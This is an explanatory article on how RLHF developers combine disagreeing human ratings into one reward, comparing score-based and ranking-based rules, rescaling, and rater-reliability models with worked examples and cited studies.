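# Aggregating noisy human ratings into one reward target: score-based and ranking-based methods

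## How many people's judgments become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a language model, on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful, tactful, or safe. People mark which candidate answers they prefer, or how good each one is, and training then makes the system more likely to produce answers like the ones they favoured. Training needs a single number for each answer, called its reward. People disagree, so developers have to choose a rule for combining their judgments into that number, and the choice can change which answer gets the highest reward.

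A *rater* is a person who judges outputs, called a voter in voting theory and an annotator or labeler in machine learning. A *response* is one possible output for a given prompt and corresponds to a candidate in an election. The *reward target* is the output of the aggregation rule, which is used to train the model. It is either one number per response or one ordering of the responses.

### From judgments to a trained model

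*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments from raters and fit a *reward model* to them, a second network that predicts a reward for any response. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

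At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT this way and described the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, and asked them to put between four and nine responses to the same prompt in order. An ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts gave a great many pairs to learn from. The team fitted its reward model to those pairs with what statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. In it, the chance that a rater prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(y) and r(y′):

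P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If the two rewards are equal, y wins 50% of the time. If y's reward is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, it wins 95% of the time. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Counting votes is not enough, because raters see only a small sample of what the system could write. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) contrast this with an election, where the candidates are few and fixed and each voter can rank them all. A reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig divide the reward model's work into two problems, generalising from judged responses to new ones and aggregating different people's judgments. They observe that researchers had worked almost exclusively on generalising.

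The last step needs a brake. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a system that trains hard enough against a proxy ends up with responses that the proxy overrates. Developers therefore charge the system for drifting from its starting point. The experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where raters picked the best of four responses, already included such a penalty, and it is still part of the standard formula that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for its starting point. Then, in slightly simplified notation, training maximises

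average reward of π's responses − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and λ sets the price of moving. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each response would be its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/λ), up to a common factor. Take two responses that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 1. With λ = 1 the better-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other; with λ = 0.2 it becomes about 148 times as likely. So a slight misjudgment in how the ratings were combined need not stay slight, a point Halpern and colleagues make too.

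RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. Those tasks don't need human raters. The aggregation problem remains for style, tone, harm, and the many requests that have no single correct reply.

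### Error and disagreement

Any two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high for such a complex task. Even though the contractors were screened and trained, two of them still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. They might disagree for two very different reasons.

One source of disagreement is error. Suppose the raters share a standard, such as that a summary must not contradict the article, but some of them misread the article. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes a view of voting that fits this case, in which some candidates really are better than others and each vote is a noisy observation of which are better. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, who supposed that each voter orders a pair of candidates correctly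 with some probability p greater than one half. If the voters also err independently, then with two candidates the majority's choice is the maximum likelihood estimate, the answer under which the observed votes were most probable; *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) has the derivation. For example, a vote of three to two for x over y has probability proportional to p³(1−p)² if x is better and p²(1−p)³ if y is better, and the first is larger whenever p exceeds one half.

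Under these assumptions, extra raters are worth paying for. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 84% of the time, and 25 such raters about 98%. But much of this gain depends on the raters making their errors independently. If all 25 share a bias toward long answers, adding more raters with that bias repeats the mistake and makes the wrong result look more certain.

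The other reason raters disagree is that they want different things. One rater likes a three-line answer and another likes a page of detail, and neither is mistaken. Conitzer and Sandholm distinguish the view of votes as noisy readings from this one, in which preferences are personal, there is no prior fact for them to reflect, and the purpose of the vote is to reach a compromise that serves the voters' combined welfare. Hiring more raters then only measures the split more exactly. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, a panel of ten thousand will split very close to 60/40, and the developer still has to decide how to treat the 40%. Estimation can't settle that, because there is no hidden quantity to estimate. It has to be settled by a collective decision, which is the subject of voting theory.

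Standard RLHF treats every conflict between raters as error. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that its methods assume one true reward function that all raters reflect up to noise. When raters differ in their values, fitting a single reward model still combines their preferences, but in a way that nobody openly chose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in some broader sense.

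*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual judgments from two public datasets to see why raters disagree. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Excluding pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length, a matter of taste, played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one reasonable reading played a part in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or forgiven, in 14% and 24%. These shares are rough because the researchers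 agreed only moderately with each other about the causes (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, the gap is wide enough to conclude that taste played a part in more disputes than error did.

Conflicting ratings may not mostly reflect sincere differences between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for raters who disagreed with themselves. One person in the PRISM dataset scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which differences in values between people cannot explain. Among 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by 15 points or more, the researchers judged that 25 involved no real preference and that in another 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot.

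They also found that such inconsistency does not cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap could come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They say it is still an open question whether the filtered data train a better reward model.

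Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently, which is neither error nor a conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean comforting. Each rater applies their own meaning consistently, so asking them again won't expose the problem. The sensible fix is to rewrite the question before aggregating the answers.

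Anonymous votes alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart. Repeat ratings help, as does information about the raters. Ivey (2025) built *NUTMEG*, a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the truth better than traditional aggregation did. But most feedback data contain an unsorted mix of errors and real disagreements, so a developer has to choose an aggregation rule without knowing whether the minority on a given prompt is mistaken or holds a different view.

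### Five raters and three responses

Rules for combining ratings fall into two families. A *score-based method* combines the numbers that raters assign, for example by taking their mean or median. A *ranking-based method* uses only the order in which raters place the responses. This second family includes methods that use pairwise comparisons. Converting a rater's scores into a ranking discards the sizes of the gaps between them, so the scores can't be recovered from the ranking.

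Even within one family the rule matters. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 rankings of three alternatives in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* treats the choice of a rule as itself a value judgment for this reason. The split between the two families shows up with only five raters. Suppose that they score responses A, B and C from 0 to 10:

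| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Rater 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Mean | 4.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

If only the order of each rater's preferences counts, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, because raters 1 to 3 prefer it to each of them. Its *majority margin*, the share of raters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the opponent, is 0.2 in both comparisons. A is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

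B's mean score is 2.6 points higher than A's. The first three raters each score B one point lower than A, but the other two each score it eight points higher.

The *regret* of a choice measures how bad it is, as the average utility of the best response minus the average utility of the response chosen. Utility means how good a response really is for a rater, on a scale that allows comparison between people. If the scores in the table are true utilities, B is best, with an average of 7.2. Choosing B has a regret of 0, choosing A 2.6, and choosing C 4.0. Picking a response at random would give an average utility of 5.0 and a regret of 2.2, so the response that wins every majority contest does worse than chance.

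The conclusion depends on that "if", which may not hold. Raters 4 and 5 may use the ends of the scale where others would write 4 or 6, or they may have noticed that extreme numbers pull a mean further. Even so, the mean would favour A only if their gap between A and B shrank from eight points to below one and a half. But other scores fit the same rankings. If the first three raters give A 9, B 2 and C 1, and the other two give A 4, B 6 and C 5, every rater's order stays the same, but A now averages 7.0 and B only 3.6, so a developer who chose B would incur a regret of 3.4. Someone who sees only the rankings cannot tell which set of scores produced them.

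Nor does it settle the matter to assume that all five raters share one standard and that some have simply made mistakes. On Condorcet's assumption that each pairwise judgment is right with the same probability above one half, the likeliest true order is A, B, C, because 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments agree with it and no other order does as well. If instead each score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error of the same spread, the mean is the best estimate and B comes first. (Three 7s and two 1s for the same response look less like scatter around one value than like two groups of people, but five ratings are too few to be sure.)

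So the same table supports two reward targets. Most raters prefer A, and that stays true however their scales are stretched or compressed, as long as each rater's order is preserved. But B has the higher average if the scores can be taken at face value. Choosing between them depends on when raters' scores are trustworthy enough to override a majority, and on how much a developer loses by guessing wrong.

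## Choosing whether to collect scores or comparisons

The five-rater table could show a conflict between the mean and the majority only because the raters had given scores. So a developer has to decide what to ask raters before choosing a rule for combining their answers. A developer who collects scores can always turn them into a ranking later, but a comparison that a rater makes directly is often more accurate than one inferred from two scores.

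### Strength of preference

A pair of scores records how much a rater prefers one response to another, while a comparison records only which one the rater prefers. The size of the preference matters whenever training has to trade one improvement against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, which is worth 100 units. Another model writes slightly better on the other two, which is worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 units overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can pick the preferred model in every such case, because the same comparisons fit many different sets of values.

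The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose one over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two gaps as equal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

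They instead asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. To keep people who name large sums from dominating, they divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. The raters reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices. I would expect some of that advantage anyway, since only the first model had learned from amounts. The amounts were also hypothetical, because nobody actually paid. Still, the result is hard to explain if the amounts were mostly noise.

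### Differing scales and unstable answers

Raters use scoring scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another person's 5. A response's mean score therefore depends on its raters' habits as well as its quality. Developers can correct for some of this afterwards, but comparisons avoid it, since a rater who scores everything generously can still say which of two responses is better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a clean recent test of the two formats, though it used paintings rather than a language model's output. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, each judged 50 paintings of their kind. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also chose between pairs of paintings on the same qualities. The same experts judged the same paintings both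 ways, so neither the experts nor the paintings can explain a difference in the results. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores. Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality and only 50 scores, which by itself would make the comparison rankings steadier, but the team reports that the advantage remained after they equalised the number of judgments.

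Zhao and colleagues got a more reliable order from comparisons than from scores, but they still needed scores to place that order on the 1–5 scale. They used two statistical methods to turn the comparisons into values on that scale, and the results of the two methods differed by 0.28 points on average. The difference fell to 0.16 when they tied both methods to a few paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on.

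Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for language-model responses and, independently, direct comparisons of the same responses. The two formats agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs. In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

Some of the mismatch is also ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth rater's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side had called a tie. The same half credit raises the agreement between scores and comparisons to 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that changing the format reduced agreement more than changing the rater did.

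Comparisons are noisy too, even when the same person repeats them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If a person's errors on the two occasions are independent and every pair is equally hard, this means people choose the response they really prefer 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Participants who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 for "slightly better". These samples are too small to establish a difference, but the pattern is consistent with close calls being the easiest to reverse.

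The format may also change which option people prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a psychology finding in which people choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B a higher score. Adding more raters won't remove this conflict.

### How much less noisy comparisons are

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) showed that scores can be the worse choice, even though a developer can always convert them into comparisons. If people compared two things by first scoring each and then subtracting, direct comparisons would offer nothing extra, because processing data can't add information to it. But people may compare in some other way, and then a direct comparison can contain less error than the difference between two scores.

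They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task they recruited 100 workers and assigned them at random to one of two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and the other asked which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counted a tie as half an error, and checked how often each version put two items in the wrong order. These are the figures from the later version of the work, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*:

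| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
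| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons produced fewer errors than scores on all five tasks with a known answer, by 2 to 11 percentage points. The last two tasks have no known answer, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed, and some of that disagreement may come from differences in taste. Those two tasks are the most like judging a chatbot, and comparisons did slightly worse on one of them.

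The times in the table are for the whole task rather than a single answer, and each comparison involves two items. If the comparison version asked for fewer answers, the time saved per answer was smaller than it appears from the table.

Fewer errors per answer don't automatically make comparisons the better purchase, because each one conveys at most a single bit: this item or that one. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues worked out how fast the error shrinks as answers accumulate. Suppose that d responses each have a true quality, and that a developer spreads n answers evenly over them. A score equals the true quality plus a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with standard deviation s. A comparison depends on the true difference plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation c, and the rater picks the first response if the total is positive. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative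 of Bradley–Terry. For the best possible estimator, facing the least favourable set of true qualities, the average squared error per response is

scores: s² · d/n

comparisons: between L · c² · d/n and U · c² · d/n

where L and U depend only on how widely the true qualities can range relative to c. The line for scores is easy to check. Each response receives n/d scores, and averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. The line for comparisons is the surprising one, since the error shrinks at the same rate, d/n, even though each answer says so much less.

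Once n is large enough, the choice of format therefore doesn't depend on the number of raters or responses. Comparisons are certain to estimate better if c² is below s²/U, and scores are certain to estimate better if c² is above s²/L. The result doesn't establish which format is better between those limits, and the gap is wide. With the constants that Shah and colleagues give in the 2014 paper, U is at least 80, so the guarantee for comparisons applies only when s is at least nine times c. They don't claim to have found the exact boundary. They advise running a small pilot in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise directly.

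They also tested both formats on their own data by repeatedly drawing five workers from each version of three tasks, estimating every item's value, and comparing the estimates with the true values. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. The corresponding errors were 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling mistakes, where the two formats had been about equally noisy. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

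### Two responses and a few bad scores

A small example gives a more usable idea of where the boundary lies. Suppose that one response is truly 0.5 points better than another, and that every score has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 2. The difference between one rater's two scores then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. Write Φ(z) for the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. A single rater puts the better response first with probability

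p = Φ(0.5/2.83) = Φ(0.177) = 57.0%

Averaging over five raters divides the standard deviation by √5, to 1.26. The mean picks the better response with probability Φ(0.5/1.26) = 65%, so it's wrong about 35% of the time. A majority vote needs at least three correct raters out of five:

10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵ = 0.342 + 0.227 + 0.060 = 63%

So the majority vote is wrong about 37% of the time, only slightly more often than the mean. With 51 raters, the standard deviation of the mean difference falls to 2.83/√51 = 0.396, and the mean is wrong with probability 1 − Φ(1.26), or about 10%. The majority vote is wrong when 25 or fewer raters are correct. The number of correct raters averages 51 × 0.570 = 29.1, with a standard deviation of √(51 × 0.570 × 0.430) = 3.54, so the probability of this is about Φ((25.5 − 29.1)/3.54), or 16%.

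The vote does worse here because it discards the size of each difference without reducing the noise. Asking raters directly which response is better may reduce it. For closely matched responses, a vote makes up the loss once the noise in a comparison is about 20% lower than the noise in the difference between two scores. In this example, raters would have to be right 58.8% of the time instead of 57.0%. That 1.8-point improvement is smaller than the 2 to 11 points on Mechanical Turk, although those averages mix easy pairs with hard ones and don't transfer directly.

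The example also favors scores because it counts raters rather than answers, and each rater gives two scores but would make only one comparison. If the cost depends on the number of answers, 51 comparisons should be compared with about 52 scores, which come from 26 raters. The mean of 26 raters is wrong 18% of the time, slightly more often than the vote. For long responses, though, most of the cost is for reading time, and a rater has to read both responses in either format.

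Now let five of the 51 raters read the scale upside down, so that each gives 0 to the better response and 10 to the worse. The other 46 still favour the better response by 0.5 points on average, which adds up to 23 points. The five subtract 50. The total is therefore −27 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.83 × √46 = 19.2, and the mean picks the better response with probability

1 − Φ(27/19.2) = 1 − Φ(1.41) = 8%

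In a majority vote, the same five people vote for the worse response. The better response then needs 26 votes from the remaining 46 raters, who give it 26.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.36. Its probability of winning is about 1 − Φ((25.5 − 26.2)/3.36), or 59%.

| | Mean picks the better response | Majority picks the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters | 65% | 63% |
| 51 raters | 90% | 84% |
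| 51 raters, 5 with the scale upside down | 8% | 59% |

One confused rater shifts the total by 10 points, enough to cancel out 20 ordinary raters. With three confused raters, the mean is wrong more often than right. The majority vote doesn't reach that point until there are seven, because each rater has only one vote, however extreme their score. But when the responses are this close, the majority is small, so confused raters can still overturn it.

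The mean is the best choice when large errors are rare and overestimates balance underestimates, as with Gaussian errors. It loses this advantage when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common, even if overestimates and underestimates still balance. Under the Cauchy distribution, the standard extreme case, the average of 51 errors is spread as widely as a single error. If each score had a Cauchy error of scale 1, one rater would order the two responses correctly 58% of the time, and so would the mean of 51 raters. A majority vote among the 51 would be right about 87% of the time. Real rating scales are bounded, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, as the upside-down raters showed with scores that all stayed between 0 and 10.

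The 59% figure also depends on the developer deriving the votes from the scores. A rater who misreads a scale may have no trouble answering "Which response is better?", and if all five raters had answered that question as accurately as those who read the scale correctly, the vote would again be right 84% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues classify answers like the upside-down scores as measurement artifacts and recommend repairing the question or screening the raters. Asking for a comparison is one way to repair the question.

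### Scores first, then comparisons among the best

A developer can also collect both. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fixed budget that a developer could divide between cheap scores and more expensive comparisons. Its statistical model, SCoRa, treats a score as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. The model estimates that neutral level, which puts scores and comparisons on the same scale.

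Their first simulations showed no benefit from mixing scores and comparisons. These simulations used 100 items, equal costs and randomly chosen questions. Scores alone, comparisons alone and an even split recovered the true values about equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. The researchers then made three changes. They drew the true values from a heavy-tailed distribution, so that a few items were far better than the rest. They measured success with a correlation that gives much more weight to the best items. And they collected scores first, then comparisons, choosing pairs mostly from the items that had scored well.

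Fageot and colleagues compared scores alone, comparisons alone and mixtures of the two under fixed budgets. In one set of runs, a comparison cost three times as much as a score, the budget was 500, 1,000 or 1,500 units, and answers could take any value on a continuous scale. In another, a comparison cost eight times as much, the budget was 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 units, and each answer was yes or no. A mixture did best throughout. The gain was clearest in a third set, where the items also fell into five known groups. With 100,000 units, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for either format alone and above 0.9 for a mixture. The split hardly mattered as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget.

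Comparisons help most among the best items, because scores distinguish those items poorly. Every score measures an item against the same neutral point, and the best items all lie far above it. Suppose the probability of a thumbs-up is the Bradley–Terry probability that the item beats a neutral one. An item 4 units above neutral then gets a thumbs-up 98.2% of the time, and an item 6 units above gets one 99.8% of the time. Telling the two apart takes hundreds of ratings. In a direct comparison, the better item wins 88% of the time, so a handful of comparisons is usually enough. For items at the bottom, a score is enough to establish that they are bad, and their exact order rarely matters.

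The same priorities suit RLHF, because training moves probability towards the responses with the highest reward, so mistakes in ranking those responses do the most harm. But the size of the gain depends on assumptions that a developer would have to check. A budget of 100,000 units buys 1,000 scores for each of 100 items, whereas the datasets described earlier have about three to five raters per response. The simulated raters share one set of true values and one neutral point, so none is harsher than another. The costs are also assumed, not measured, and on Mechanical Turk workers finished the comparison version of every task sooner. If comparisons are no more expensive than scores, the case for starting with scores is much weaker, though the developer would still need a few scores to fix the scale.

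## Correcting for rating scales and unreliable raters

Before combining scores or comparisons, a developer can try to remove differences between raters that are unrelated to the responses. The developer can put every rater's scores on a common scale, and can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give the reliable ones more weight. Both corrections can also remove real differences in preference.

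### Putting scores on a common scale

Range normalisation stretches or shrinks each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. If rater i gives response y the score x, the new score is

(x − lowestᵢ) / (highestᵢ − lowestᵢ)

The standard score measures instead how far x lies from the rater's own average, in units of the rater's own standard deviation:

(x − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ

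In the five-rater example, raters 1 to 3 scored A, B and C at 7, 6 and 2. Range normalisation converts these scores to 1, 0.8 and 0. Raters 4 and 5 gave 1, 9 and 5, which become 0, 1 and 0.5. The normalised averages are 0.60 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.20 for C. Average standard scores give the same order, with B at 0.77, A at 0.07 and C at −0.83. So B's lead doesn't depend on raters 4 and 5 using more of the scale.

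Rescaling still compares people's utilities, but on a different assumption. A plain mean assumes that one point is worth the same to every rater. Range normalisation assumes that the step from worst response to best is worth the same to every rater, and the standard score assumes that every rater's utilities are equally spread out. If some people really do care more than others about a prompt, both corrections erase that. Here is a variant of the example in which they change the winner:

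| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1–3 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Raters 4–5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean of the original scores | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Mean after range normalisation | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Mean standard score | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.67 |

If we take their scores at face value, raters 4 and 5 are nearly indifferent, and choosing B has a regret of 2.2. But the same scores could also come from cautious people who never write a 1 or a 9, in which case B could be the better choice.

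The result also depends on which responses the raters see. If the table had a fourth response that all five raters scored at 0, range normalisation would put A ahead of B again, by 0.87 to 0.67. With only two responses, normalisation converts the scores of every rater who isn't indifferent to 1 and 0, so the mean becomes a majority vote. This limits the effect of raters who use the scale upside down, as in the earlier example with 51 raters.

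Developers can avoid much of this by calculating each rater's mean and spread from all their scores across many prompts. This works if raters see similar material; otherwise, a rater who happens to get weak responses will look harsh. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that scoring habits differ in HelpSteer2. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so the paper compares scores by their position in each record. The first three positions had higher average scores and less spread, while the next two had larger gaps between paired responses. Not every pair had more than three raters, so some of these differences may come from the pairs rather than the raters. Raters may also exaggerate on purpose, which some forms of rescaling are designed to withstand.

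### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Rescaling can't help with a rater who answers at random, and it leaves an upside-down rater upside down. For those cases, developers can give each rater their own comparison sharpness, β, in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that rater s prefers response y to response y′ is then

P(s prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βₛ(r(y) − r(y′))))

All raters share the same rewards r. Suppose y's reward is 2 higher than the alternative's. A rater with β = 1 chooses y 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time. At β = 0 the rater chooses y 50% of the time, whatever the rewards are. At β = −1 the rater chooses y only 12% of the time, which is as informative as 88% to anyone who knows to reverse the answer.

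Nobody knows the rewards or the β values in advance, so the method estimates both from the same comparisons. It looks for the values that maximise the likelihood

L(r, β) = ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−βₛ(r(w) − r(l))))

where the product runs over all comparisons, w is the response that rater s chose and l is the one they rejected. Let p be the probability that the current estimates give to one such choice. Increasing the likelihood changes the estimates in two ways:

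- βₛ moves in proportion to (1 − p)(r(w) − r(l)). It rises when the rater chooses the response with the higher estimated reward and falls when they choose the other one. A random rater's rises and falls roughly cancel, which leaves β near zero.
- The reward gap r(w) − r(l) moves in proportion to βₛ(1 − p). A rater with β near zero hardly affects the rewards, and a rater with negative β pushes them in the opposite direction from their answers.

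Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the method has to fix the scale by convention. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves it unchanged, so the comparisons alone don't determine whether most raters are right and a few are reversed, or most are reversed and a few are right.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fitted this model to two sets of comparisons with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. Ranking the faces by estimated reward put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, against 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The FaceAge data already excluded workers who had failed easy test questions, so there was little left to correct. In a smaller set, 624 workers judged which of two reading passages was harder. The new model scored 69.59% and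 plain Bradley–Terry 68.04%. The best score, 70.02%, came from CrowdBT, an older model in which each rater gives the Bradley–Terry answer with some probability and the opposite answer otherwise.

They then added artificial spammers to FaceAge until these made up 44.4% of all workers. Some answered at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. The plain model's ranking became much worse, while the models with a separate β for each rater held up best. An earlier method with the same formula for choices did about as well as the new one (79.20% on the original FaceAge data) but took 83 seconds instead of 7. Developers therefore have good reason to estimate reliability when they expect many bad raters, but little reason when someone has already screened them. In simulations without raters who reversed answers, the extra parameters made the results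 slightly worse when each rater had made few comparisons.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the same idea to train a neural reward model for control tasks, such as a simulated robot arm sweeping an object into a hole. All their raters were simulated, and no two judged the same pair. To settle the sign of the reward, they start with every reward equal and every rater equally trusted, so the first step counts all raters equally. In 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the learned reward always had the correct sign. With one reliable rater and three reversed raters, it never did. When training started from large random rewards instead, the success rate with three reliable raters and one reversed rater fell to 36%.

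On the sweeping task, again with one reversed rater in four, an arm trained with the new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, stayed near zero, as did MCP, which tries to dilute corrupted comparisons by mixing them with others. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half of the new method's success rate. On a running task, the new method scored about 800 and the best of the other three scored 570. Its lead was smaller when the fourth rater was random instead of reversed. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP weren't designed for consistently reversed raters. The simulated raters also followed exactly the formula that the method fits, with β set to 1, 0 or −1, and real people are unlikely to follow it so closely.

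Reversing answers can be better than discarding them. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, two reliable and three random raters produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random raters with a reversed one raised the score to 533. A similar replacement helped in three of the four cases that could be compared, though each case had only five runs.

### Reliability in language-model training

Huang and colleagues apply reliability estimates to language models, using the 227 raters of MultiPref and the unidentified raters of HelpSteer2. They assume each pair has one true preference, which may be a tie. For each rater, they estimate how often the rater gives each verdict for each possible true preference. The method again estimates these error rates together with the most likely true preferences, then drops the pairs it classifies as ties.

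The remaining pairs count for more when reliable raters agree. If raters are equally reliable and the method's scaling coefficient is 1, a three-to-two split has a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous verdict has a weight of 0.88. The researchers built this weighting into three methods that train a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses, and compared each with a version that counted raters' votes equally, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose in ten of twelve comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, the best known of the three methods, the rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Dropping the pairs that raters had felt least confident about raised the rate to 45.2%, about half that gain, but did little on a second benchmark.

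These gains don't establish that the method found careless raters. Most of the very low reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had judged only a few pairs. The method also classified 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, up from 12% under equal voting, which removed many contested pairs from training. The earlier study of these datasets found that many disputes are about length and other matters of taste. A benchmark win rate doesn't measure whether the model became worse for the people on the losing side of those disputes.

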